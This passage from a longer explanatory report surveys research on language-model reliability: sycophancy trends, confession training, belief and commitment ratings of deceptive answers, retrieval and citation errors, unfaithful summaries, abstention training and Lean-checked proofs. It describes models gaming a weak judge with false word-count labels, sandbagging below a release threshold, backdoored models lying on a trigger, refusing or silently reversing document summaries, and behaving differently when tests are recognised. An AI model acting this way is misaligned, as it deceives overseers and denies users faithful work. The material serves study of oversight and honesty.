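*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* attributes part of this disagreement to the usual measure, the share of answers that change. Suppose a user's suggestion triples the odds of the wrong answer. A model that gave the right answer a 60% probability and the wrong one 40% now gives the wrong one 67%, so its answer changes. A model that started at 90% and 10% now gives the wrong one 25%, so its answer doesn't change. The suggestion influenced both models equally, but the usual measure counts only the less certain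 one as sycophantic.

### Which weaknesses have faded

Many findings about language models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a Stanford study, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 models to repeat the tests behind 50 widely cited findings. Eight developers had released these models between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line and compared the effect's size in September 2026 with its size in the original paper. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

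| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Inventing references, miscounting letters, abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing names of software packages, hallucinating in specialist subjects |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praising whatever the user prefers, favouring one's own text when judging, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

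In 2023, 55% of the references in literature reviews by ChatGPT were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, these models rarely invented a reference.

The TechInsider headline about growing flattery is only partly right. Praise that follows the user's preference has grown stronger, but six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer hold, including the finding that models give up correct answers when challenged. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) instead measured sycophancy by comparing how many considerations a model offers for and against the user's view. Every model it tested offered more in favour, with no significant trend after 2024.

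The split probably exists because developers can check whether a model has abandoned a correct answer and penalise it for doing so, but it is much harder to check whether a poem deserves praise. Developers' choices also affect sycophancy. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found less sycophancy in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, though still a substantial amount. It also tested one programming interface twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed. A measured rate of sycophancy can therefore go out of date without users knowing.

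### A second output with its own reward

Sycophancy and other forms of cheating arise partly because a single reward has to cover many aims at once. An answer can earn points for pleasing the user or looking correct even when it is neither honest nor right. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the company describes a way to train honesty separately. It works as follows:

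1. The model answers a request, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message, which comes from the software and not the user, asks for a "confession". In it, the model lists every instruction and constraint that the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It then assesses whether the answer met each of them and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
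3. A separate model, the judge, scores the confession for the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the assessment and the coverage of uncertainties.
4. This score affects only the training of the confession. It neither raises nor lowers the reward for the answer.

If a model cheats and then admits to cheating, it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission. In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, OpenAI researchers Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself.

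In one example, a user asked for a letter in which a famous chef describes their new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. In its private reasoning, the model noted that exact counts were hard to guarantee. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. In its confession, it reported that it had described the sport but had failed to meet the word counts.

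OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on several datasets unlike its training data. The tests were designed to provoke the model into hallucinating, breaking instructions, cheating and scheming, which means secretly pursuing an aim. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

That figure counts all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. A model that broke its instructions in 10% of cases and failed to confess to 44% of those breaches would also score 4.4%. The share of breaches that a model confesses to could therefore be much lower than 95.6%.

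### Why admitting can be easier than hiding

If a model can learn to fool the judge of its answers, it might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. OpenAI tested this by having a weaker model judge both. The task was to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to fool the judge with false labels such as "(12)", so the judge caught fewer and fewer of the failed answers. Over the same period, the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly 100% of its failures.

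Barak and colleagues explain the difference with a programming task. Suppose an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. After using the trick, the model can deny it or admit it. If the judge accepts a false denial half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time.

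This condition is often easy to meet. A model that has used a trick can point to the lines of code that contain it, so the judge has to check only that claim. To catch a false denial, the judge would have to search the whole answer for faults. The confession reward can therefore favour honesty even when the judge is easy to fool.

The judge does not need a label showing whether the answer broke a rule, so developers can add confession training to all their ordinary reinforcement learning tasks, as Barak and colleagues propose, not just to special tests of honesty.

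### What the training changed

For the follow-up in January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a slightly improved version of the training. Each test had its own definition of bad behaviour. A judge model sorted the confessions into five groups according to whether the model

- reported the bad behaviour as a failure to meet an objective,
- mentioned it without calling it a failure,
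- was unsure whether it had happened,
- did not mention it, or
- denied it.

When the model had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to report a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. Training changed little in cases where the model had behaved well, because the original model already rarely confessed to things it had not done.

The results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The model had read that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers without saying it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. But developers most need to know the motive, since wrong answers alone could come from a lack of ability.

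They also compared confessions with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A second model monitoring the first often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some tests. Many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which confessions are not designed to report. A confession may also leave out problems that its format does not cover. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning, so they could remain useful if future models' reasoning becomes unreadable.

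### More honest or more thorough?

Sam Marks, who leads a group at Anthropic that studied similar training, doubts that OpenAI's results show an improvement in honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and it had no obvious reason to lie in its confessions during the tests. OpenAI's researchers looked for deliberate omissions in the trained model's confessions and found none, but when they later checked the untrained model, they found none there either. Marks therefore suspects that the training mainly made the confessions more thorough. That would still be useful, but it would not show that the method works on a model inclined to hide something.

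Marks's group found that training a model to report honestly on itself can reduce lying. Across five kinds of test not in the training data, the average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%. Three of the five used models the researchers had trained to lie. But such training seems to help only if it includes situations in which the model would otherwise have lied. In another team's experiment, rewarding honest reports had almost no effect on a model whose reports were already honest.

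The group had less success with a separate channel reserved for honesty, which is the main idea behind confessions. They tried several ways to set one up, but none worked better than training the assistant to be more honest in general. When they had trained the assistant to lie about something, it repeated the lie in the supposedly honest channel. Marks still expects that researchers can make such a channel work.

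OpenAI's researchers reply that the word-count experiment gave the model something to hide, because the model had learned to cheat. Its confessions still became more accurate. But the experiment had no comparison model that learned to cheat in the same way without confession training. OpenAI's researchers would expect the accuracy of that model's confessions to stay the same, whereas Marks thinks it might improve anyway. Running this comparison would help settle the disagreement.

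### When a confession fails

Confessions do little to expose honest mistakes, because a model cannot confess to an error it has not recognised. In OpenAI's tests, nearly all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from errors the model had not noticed. A model that has learned a wrong birthday from its training text can state the date and then truthfully report that it knows of no error.

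Confessions can also fail when the judge cannot tell true ones from false ones. A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a LessWrong post, describes misbehaviour that people would find hard to notice, such as tampering with a measurement. If the model reports that everything is fine, checking that report is as hard as checking the original work. The model could also confess to a trivial fault and leave out the serious one. In such cases, admitting the serious fault is no longer the easier way to earn the reward.

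Another commenter on the same post distinguishes noise from bias in the judge's scores. If the judge makes random mistakes in 20% of cases, an honest confession earns the reward 80% of the time and a dishonest one 20%, so training still favours honesty. But if the judge accepts every denial of one kind of fault, the model can learn to deny that fault, and more training will strengthen the habit.

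### Confidence in deceptive answers

A simpler way to get a report on an answer is to ask the model how likely the answer is to be true. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reports reveal deception. Three open models rated each of their answers from 0 to 1 on "belief", how likely the answer was to be correct, and on "commitment", how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. A separate model read the reasoning and the answer and flagged attempts to mislead.

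When the researchers told the models to give false answers, average belief in the deceptive answers was between 0.05 and 0.12, while average commitment was between 0.21 and 0.52. Telling the models to sound as certain as possible raised commitment further. In one set of scenarios, commitment for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rose from 0.44 to 0.85, but its belief stayed below 0.1.

The same pattern appeared in scenarios where nobody asked for a falsehood but pressure or a conflict of interest encouraged one. In Qwen and another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, average commitment was higher than belief for deceptive answers and slightly lower for the rest. When the researchers showed the models their answers again in a new conversation, the deceptive ones still got lower belief ratings.

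Commitment is closer to what readers notice. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same question, in 78% of cases they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. Belief better predicted whether an answer was deceptive. Among answers the model had not been asked to falsify, low belief separated deceptive answers from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM. The score of 0.99 in the abstract comes from an analysis that also included instructed lies, which are easier to detect.

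Asad and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen on nearly 22,000 unethical answers. On one benchmark, the share of deceptive answers with high commitment rose from 5% to 40%, while average belief barely changed. When asked about its deceptive answers, the fine-tuned model still identified 95% to 99% of them as deceptive. This supports the idea behind confessions, because the model could still report deception after training that made its behaviour worse.

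After other training, low belief was no longer a sign of a false answer. Asad and colleagues tested models that earlier researchers had trained to answer questions falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. With that trigger, the false answers from versions of Gemma and Qwen had average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. For the Qwen version, belief ratings distinguished false answers from true ones no better than chance. Training on Kumar, Eilender and Anderson's invented documents also changed which claims a model represented as true. After such training, a model may honestly report that its false answer is true.

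### The limits of present assurance

Confession training rewards a model when a judge rates its confession as honest. The rating will often be correct, especially when the confession points to evidence. But a model could also score well by learning what the judge accepts, so a high score alone doesn't show that the model is honest. To tell the difference, researchers need cases where they already know what the model did, and these may differ from the cases that matter most.

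The same problem affects other evidence about whether models behave as their developers intend. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

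A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the effect is large, a rate of honest confessions measured in tests may not hold in ordinary use.

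Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognise tests without Anthropic detecting it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions.

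Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They did not have the greater access to information that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms for future reviews. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they cannot check the tests and monitoring records behind it, so they cannot rule out misalignment that the company has missed.

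## Retrieval: answers that cite a source

The same model writes both the answer and the confession about it, so a reader who doubts the answer has some reason to doubt the confession too. Retrieval gives the reader a source outside the model. Software finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them and cites them. The model still writes by predicting tokens, but a reader can open the cited page and compare it with the answer, which counts against premise 3.

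### From a question to a citation

A typical system works in four steps:

1. **Search.** Software looks through a large collection, such as the web or a legal database. It may match keywords. It may also turn the question and each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for documents whose numbers are close to the question's.
2. **Selection.** The software filters the results and extracts the passages that seem most relevant.
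3. **Answering.** The model receives these passages along with the question and writes an answer.
4. **Citing.** The model attaches links or references to its claims.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare retrieval to an open-book exam. If someone asks when the US Supreme Court decided an obscure case, a model without retrieval may have to guess the year, as it does with a stranger's birthday. With retrieval, software finds the case in a database and adds it to the model's input, so the model can copy the year.

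With retrieval, the answer depends on the document and on every step between the document and the answer, rather than on the model's memory.

### How the errors multiply

Suppose that the search finds the right passage 95% of the time, that the model reports the passage faithfully in 97% of those cases, and that 98% of the faithfully reported passages are true. The share of answers that pass all three tests is

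0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.903

Each step fails at most one time in twenty, but in about one answer in ten the model doesn't find a true source and report it correctly. Some of those answers will still be right, for instance because the model remembered the fact. The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of such claims in an answer, as in LeCun's formula.

These percentages are invented, but they show why it matters which step is weakest. Perfect reporting would raise the total only to 93%, while a perfect search would raise it to 95%.

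### Three ways a citation can fail

When a language model cites a source, the source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support the claim but be wrong. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) of AI assistants' answers about news, contains examples of all three.

ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each produced links to web pages that did not exist, some of them on the broadcasters' sites. Anyone who clicks such a link can tell that it doesn't work, but may not know why. Norway's broadcaster, NRK, worried that readers would think it had quietly removed an article. Queen and Zou found that newer models rarely invent references.

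Checking whether a real source supports a claim takes more work, because someone has to read the source. Finland's broadcaster, Yle, described "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but do not support it. When the BBC asked Perplexity about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the answer included three quotations. The BBC could not find two of them in the cited articles or anywhere else, and Perplexity had changed the wording of the third.

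Even careful reading may not reveal that a source is wrong or out of date. Copilot answered a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity treated a satirical column about Tesla owners as fact. A reader has to notice the date or recognise the satire to catch these errors.

### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

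Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy retrieval systems, after courts punished several for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested its product, Lexis+ AI, and two from Thomson Reuters. They preregistered 202 questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

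The three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60%, either refusing to answer or leaving out its sources.

The figures are a poor guide to today's tools, because those products have since changed, and to routine questions, because the test included 22 questions with false premises and 70 about recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions. The individual failures are more instructive. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided. The search had probably matched the fictional judge's first name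 with the surname of the plaintiff, William Luther.

In another example, Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion law that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real case that no court had overturned, but that case described the older ruling that set the standard. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A link to a real document satisfies a narrow reading of LexisNexis's promise, but it does not show that the document still reflects the law.

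### News answers in 2025 and 2026

For the BBC/EBU study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

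An accurate answer without a link could count towards the 45%, so that figure is not an error rate. Gemini raised it considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for the other assistants. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and it often wrote phrases such as "according to CBC News" without linking to anything from CBC. Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible, and the study suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its material.

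The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among its own answers, the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, although the two rounds used different versions of some products. The assistants also refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first round.

In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the 2025 figures. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes the closest thing to an update, though it is a different kind of test. Over two weeks in February 2026, researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news, drawn from six regional services in different languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, and Grok 4 got 95.0%.

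The researchers also classified the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8%, the chatbot failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it answered from a different source on the same topic. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant seafarers as 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language page with a figure of 10% to 12% and answered 10%. Accuracy on Hindi questions averaged 79.3%, against about 90% for the other languages. When the chatbots found the right source, they almost always gave the right answer.

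Some search failures have legal causes. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its articles, so a chatbot whose developer complies may never receive the page with the answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC.

The chatbots' accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower when they had to write their own answers than when they answered multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell much further when the question contained a mistake. The researchers altered one detail in some of the US and Canadian questions to make the premise false. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on the ordinary versions, but between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. A person who half-remembers a story and asks about it may therefore get much worse answers than the headline figures suggest.

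### The same question on another day

A reader who checks a chatbot's answer may get a different one the next day, because the software usually picks each token partly at random and the search results change. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, launched in 2026. For ten weeks, the charity's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. They graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

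Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it. A handful of answers were clearly inconsistent from one day to the next, and one model abandoned a previously coherent answer.

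A chatbot should change its answer when a benefit rate goes up. For a stable fact, though, a change means that at least one answer was wrong or incomplete. Twenty-two questions are too few to give a general error rate, but asking them every day reveals a problem that a test on a single day would miss.

### Detailed answers with and without search

Most of the Stanford questions had a short answer in a single article. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers in *HalluHard*. They wrote 950 questions on law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming, and a second model added two follow-up questions to each. For each sampled claim outside programming, a judge model looked up and read the cited source, then checked whether the reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

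Web search cut the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But on the legal questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was higher with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%).

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also published the share of claims with a faulty reference. Subtracting it from the total hallucination rate gives the share with a real source that does not support the claim:

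| Model | Faulty reference | Real source, claim unsupported | Real source, claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the faulty references for both models, but for GPT-5.2 Thinking it hardly changed the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. The researchers point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open directly from the search results. GPT cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopaedia-style pages, which probably explains part of the difference between them.

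This seems to conflict with Stanford's finding that chatbots almost always read the right source correctly, but the tasks were very different. Each of Stanford's multiple-choice news questions called for one detail, while answers to HalluHard's research questions contained roughly a dozen claims each, all needing their own support. The weakest step was search in the Stanford test and faithful reporting in HalluHard.

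A claim can be true even if the cited paper does not contain it, so the hallucination rates do not measure how often claims were false. The judge also made mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and did not test whether the sources were right. Stronger models have since replaced both models.

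In long conversations, between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer also reappeared in later answers. The first answer had become part of the model's input, so the model was drawing on its own mistake as well as on the documents.

### When a model overrides its document

A model may misreport a document because the document contradicts the model's beliefs. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues found in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) that post-training makes this more common. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents styled as reports on large scientific studies. The documents in each pair differed only in the main claim, which agreed with what models generally believe in one version and contradicted it in the other. For example, one version might conclude that a vaccine is safe and the other that it is harmful.

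The researchers had 22 versions of language models summarise every document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written. The model could add a warning that the claim was false, provided that it kept the warning clearly separate. The main measure was

gap = faithful share when the model agrees − faithful share when it disagrees

Every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and faithfully summarised 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with. On political and moral questions, where the models had no firm belief, ordinary summaries were nearly always faithful.

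Much of the gap appeared during direct preference optimisation, the training stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, the gap grew from 4.2 points to 31.2. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that reversed the document's claim without telling the reader rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data teach models to treat faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answer. But preference training added 11.5 points even in an experiment without safety data, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Asking the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to reason first widened its gap from 26.1 points to 40.7.

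Whether overriding a document is a fault depends on what the user asked for. Someone who asks what a report concludes needs its conclusion, even if it is mistaken. A clinic that uses a model to take notes needs the symptoms the patient described, including those that make no medical sense. But someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe is better served by a model that rejects a bad report than by one that repeats it, as long as the model discloses the disagreement. If it silently replaces the report's claim with a true one and still cites the report, the reader gets a correct statement with a reference that contradicts it.

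Refusals also count as unfaithful in this gap, although a refusal misleads nobody. On the safety topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6% of the documents it disagreed with and silently reversed the claims in only 1.3%, so its large gap reflects unhelpfulness much more than deception. The experiment used single documents that stated false claims in authoritative language, so its figures do not measure how often a search-based chatbot overrides an ordinary web page.

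### Training a retrieval system to abstain

A retrieval system should abstain when its search returns nothing useful, but the BBC/EBU study recorded almost no refusals, which suggests that commercial assistants rarely abstained. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained models to choose between answering from a set of documents and writing "I don't know". Before this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was overconfident. On one set of questions, its confidence (the average probability of its tokens) differed from its accuracy by about 32 points, and many of its wrong answers had a confidence above 80%.

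Their method has the model respond to each question several times. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Both also lose half the Brier penalty, so a confident mistake loses more points than a hesitant one. The reward for abstaining depends on how the model's other responses to the same question turned out.

Suppose that two of eight responses abstain, one is right and five are wrong. If every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand, there is now a 93.75% probability that the model would answer this question correctly less than half the time. Each abstention then earns

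0.5 × (2 × 0.9375 − 1) = 0.44 points

If five responses had been right and one wrong, each abstention would have lost 0.44 points. The scoring therefore rewards the model for abstaining on questions it usually gets wrong and penalises it for abstaining on those it usually gets right.

Across two models and three sets of questions, the method cut the average calibration error by 30.8%. The models also answered a larger share of questions correctly than they did with competing methods. But the reward compares each answer only with a reference answer, regardless of whether the documents support it. A model that ignored the documents and recalled the right answer from its training would get the same reward. The method can therefore make answers more reliable without making citations more faithful.

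### What a citation can guarantee

Software can guarantee that a cited source exists by opening the link before it displays the answer. It can also guarantee that a quotation is exact by searching the source for it, which would have caught Perplexity's quotations about the Birmingham strike. Neither check shows that a paraphrase follows from the passage. That takes judgement, and even HalluHard's two human annotators disagreed on about one claim in thirteen. Comparing an answer with its source also can't establish whether the passage itself is true.

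Retrieval makes a claim easier to check, but somebody still has to check it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. In BBC research from 2025, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. People who never open the links are relying on the system's error rate, whether or not they know what it is, and a longer list of sources does not lower it.

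## Checked proofs and statistical filters: guarantees from outside the model

A reader who opens a cited source still has to judge whether it supports the claim. In mathematics and some software engineering, a language model can instead write a proof of its claim, and a separate program can check every step. Because this check doesn't depend on the model, it is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a model's assertions can never be trusted. Statistical filters offer a weaker guarantee for claims that can't be proved this way.

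### How Lean checks a proof

The mathematician Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave it to software. Lean is the most popular such program among mathematicians. A very short example, similar to one in the Wikipedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, proves that the order of two propositions joined by "and" doesn't matter:

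```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that, given a proof h of "*A* and *B*", "*B* and *A*" is true. The second line proves this by splitting h into its two halves and returning them in the opposite order. Lean checks that the first item returned is a proof of *B* and the second a proof of *A*. If the proof returned them in their original order, Lean would reject it.

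Longer proofs combine many such steps and can use any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in mathlib, Lean's shared library. A theorem counts as proved only if a small proof-checking program called the kernel accepts its proof.

The kernel receives the statement, the definitions and the proof, but no information about where the proof came from, so it gives the same verdict whether a professor or a next-token predictor wrote it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the components that help people write proofs are untrusted by design. Someone could bypass them and give the kernel a bad proof directly, so the kernel has to be able to reject it without their help.

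An unreliable model can therefore produce reliable theorems. If each of a model's attempts at a proof has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts will succeed. The kernel rejects the failed attempts, so they use computing time but don't mislead the reader.

### AI-written proofs in 2026

Formal proofs used to take too much work for most mathematicians. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

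On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, and it withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena Project, notes that about 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did. If the proofs had been fully formalized, Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

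Three withdrawals in 722 papers don't give an error rate, because nobody had finished checking the rest. One of the other papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard some optimisation problems are to solve even approximately. This paper did have a Lean certificate. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for many years, could not read the paper without help from AI. So a certificate can give people a reason to believe a theorem before anyone can explain why it is true.

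In November, the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) published *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) with a complete Lean version. The result implies that quantum computers are at most polynomially faster than ordinary ones on random inputs. A research system running a non-public Anthropic model found the proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson recalls blogging in 2019 about an earlier attempted solution that turned out to be wrong.

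Later that month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends a hypothesis from 1859. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to another post by Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading one line per second without a break would take about 200 days, so confidence in the proof has to come mainly from software.

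### Proofs about software

Programs can have formal proofs too. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

Developers usually look for crashes in such libraries by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. But even a ten-byte input has more than a million billion billion possible values, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. Claude instead proved that the tested code would finish normally on every input below a size limit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

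Claude wrote these proofs for Rocq, a proof checker older than Lean. They total about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Anthropic develops a technique for formal verification of existing software using AI* (2026). While working on them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

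According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover parts of a library that no test program uses, or a processor that behaves differently from the model. They also don't rule out a program finishing normally with the wrong answer.

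### Whether the statement means what people think

A proof checker certifies only the formal statement, so a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses what its author meant. The Xena Project gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

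This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the formal version required *n* to be both greater than 3 and less than 3. No number meets that condition, so the statement would be trivially true. The kernel would correctly accept a very short proof, but it wouldn't be a proof of Fermat's theorem.

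An expert can spot such a slip in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of a large branch of algebra. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a wrong definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof should have failed. But a definition that was too broad could still have gone unnoticed.

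Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that states a different theorem from the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could still have assumed that the kernel had checked the main theorem.

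The Xena Project recommends asking four questions about any such code, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

The third question matters because an author could add "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom and then "prove" it. Lean can list a theorem's axioms, so this trick is easy to detect. Software can answer the last three questions, but the first needs a reader. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* shows the difference with seven tiny files, five of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The three files that relied on misleading definitions or types passed every automated check, including one by a second kernel, and only reading the definitions revealed the problem.

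Artificial Wasteland's own website had the same weakness without any intent to deceive. Six kernels accepted all 26 of its Lean files, but 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved.

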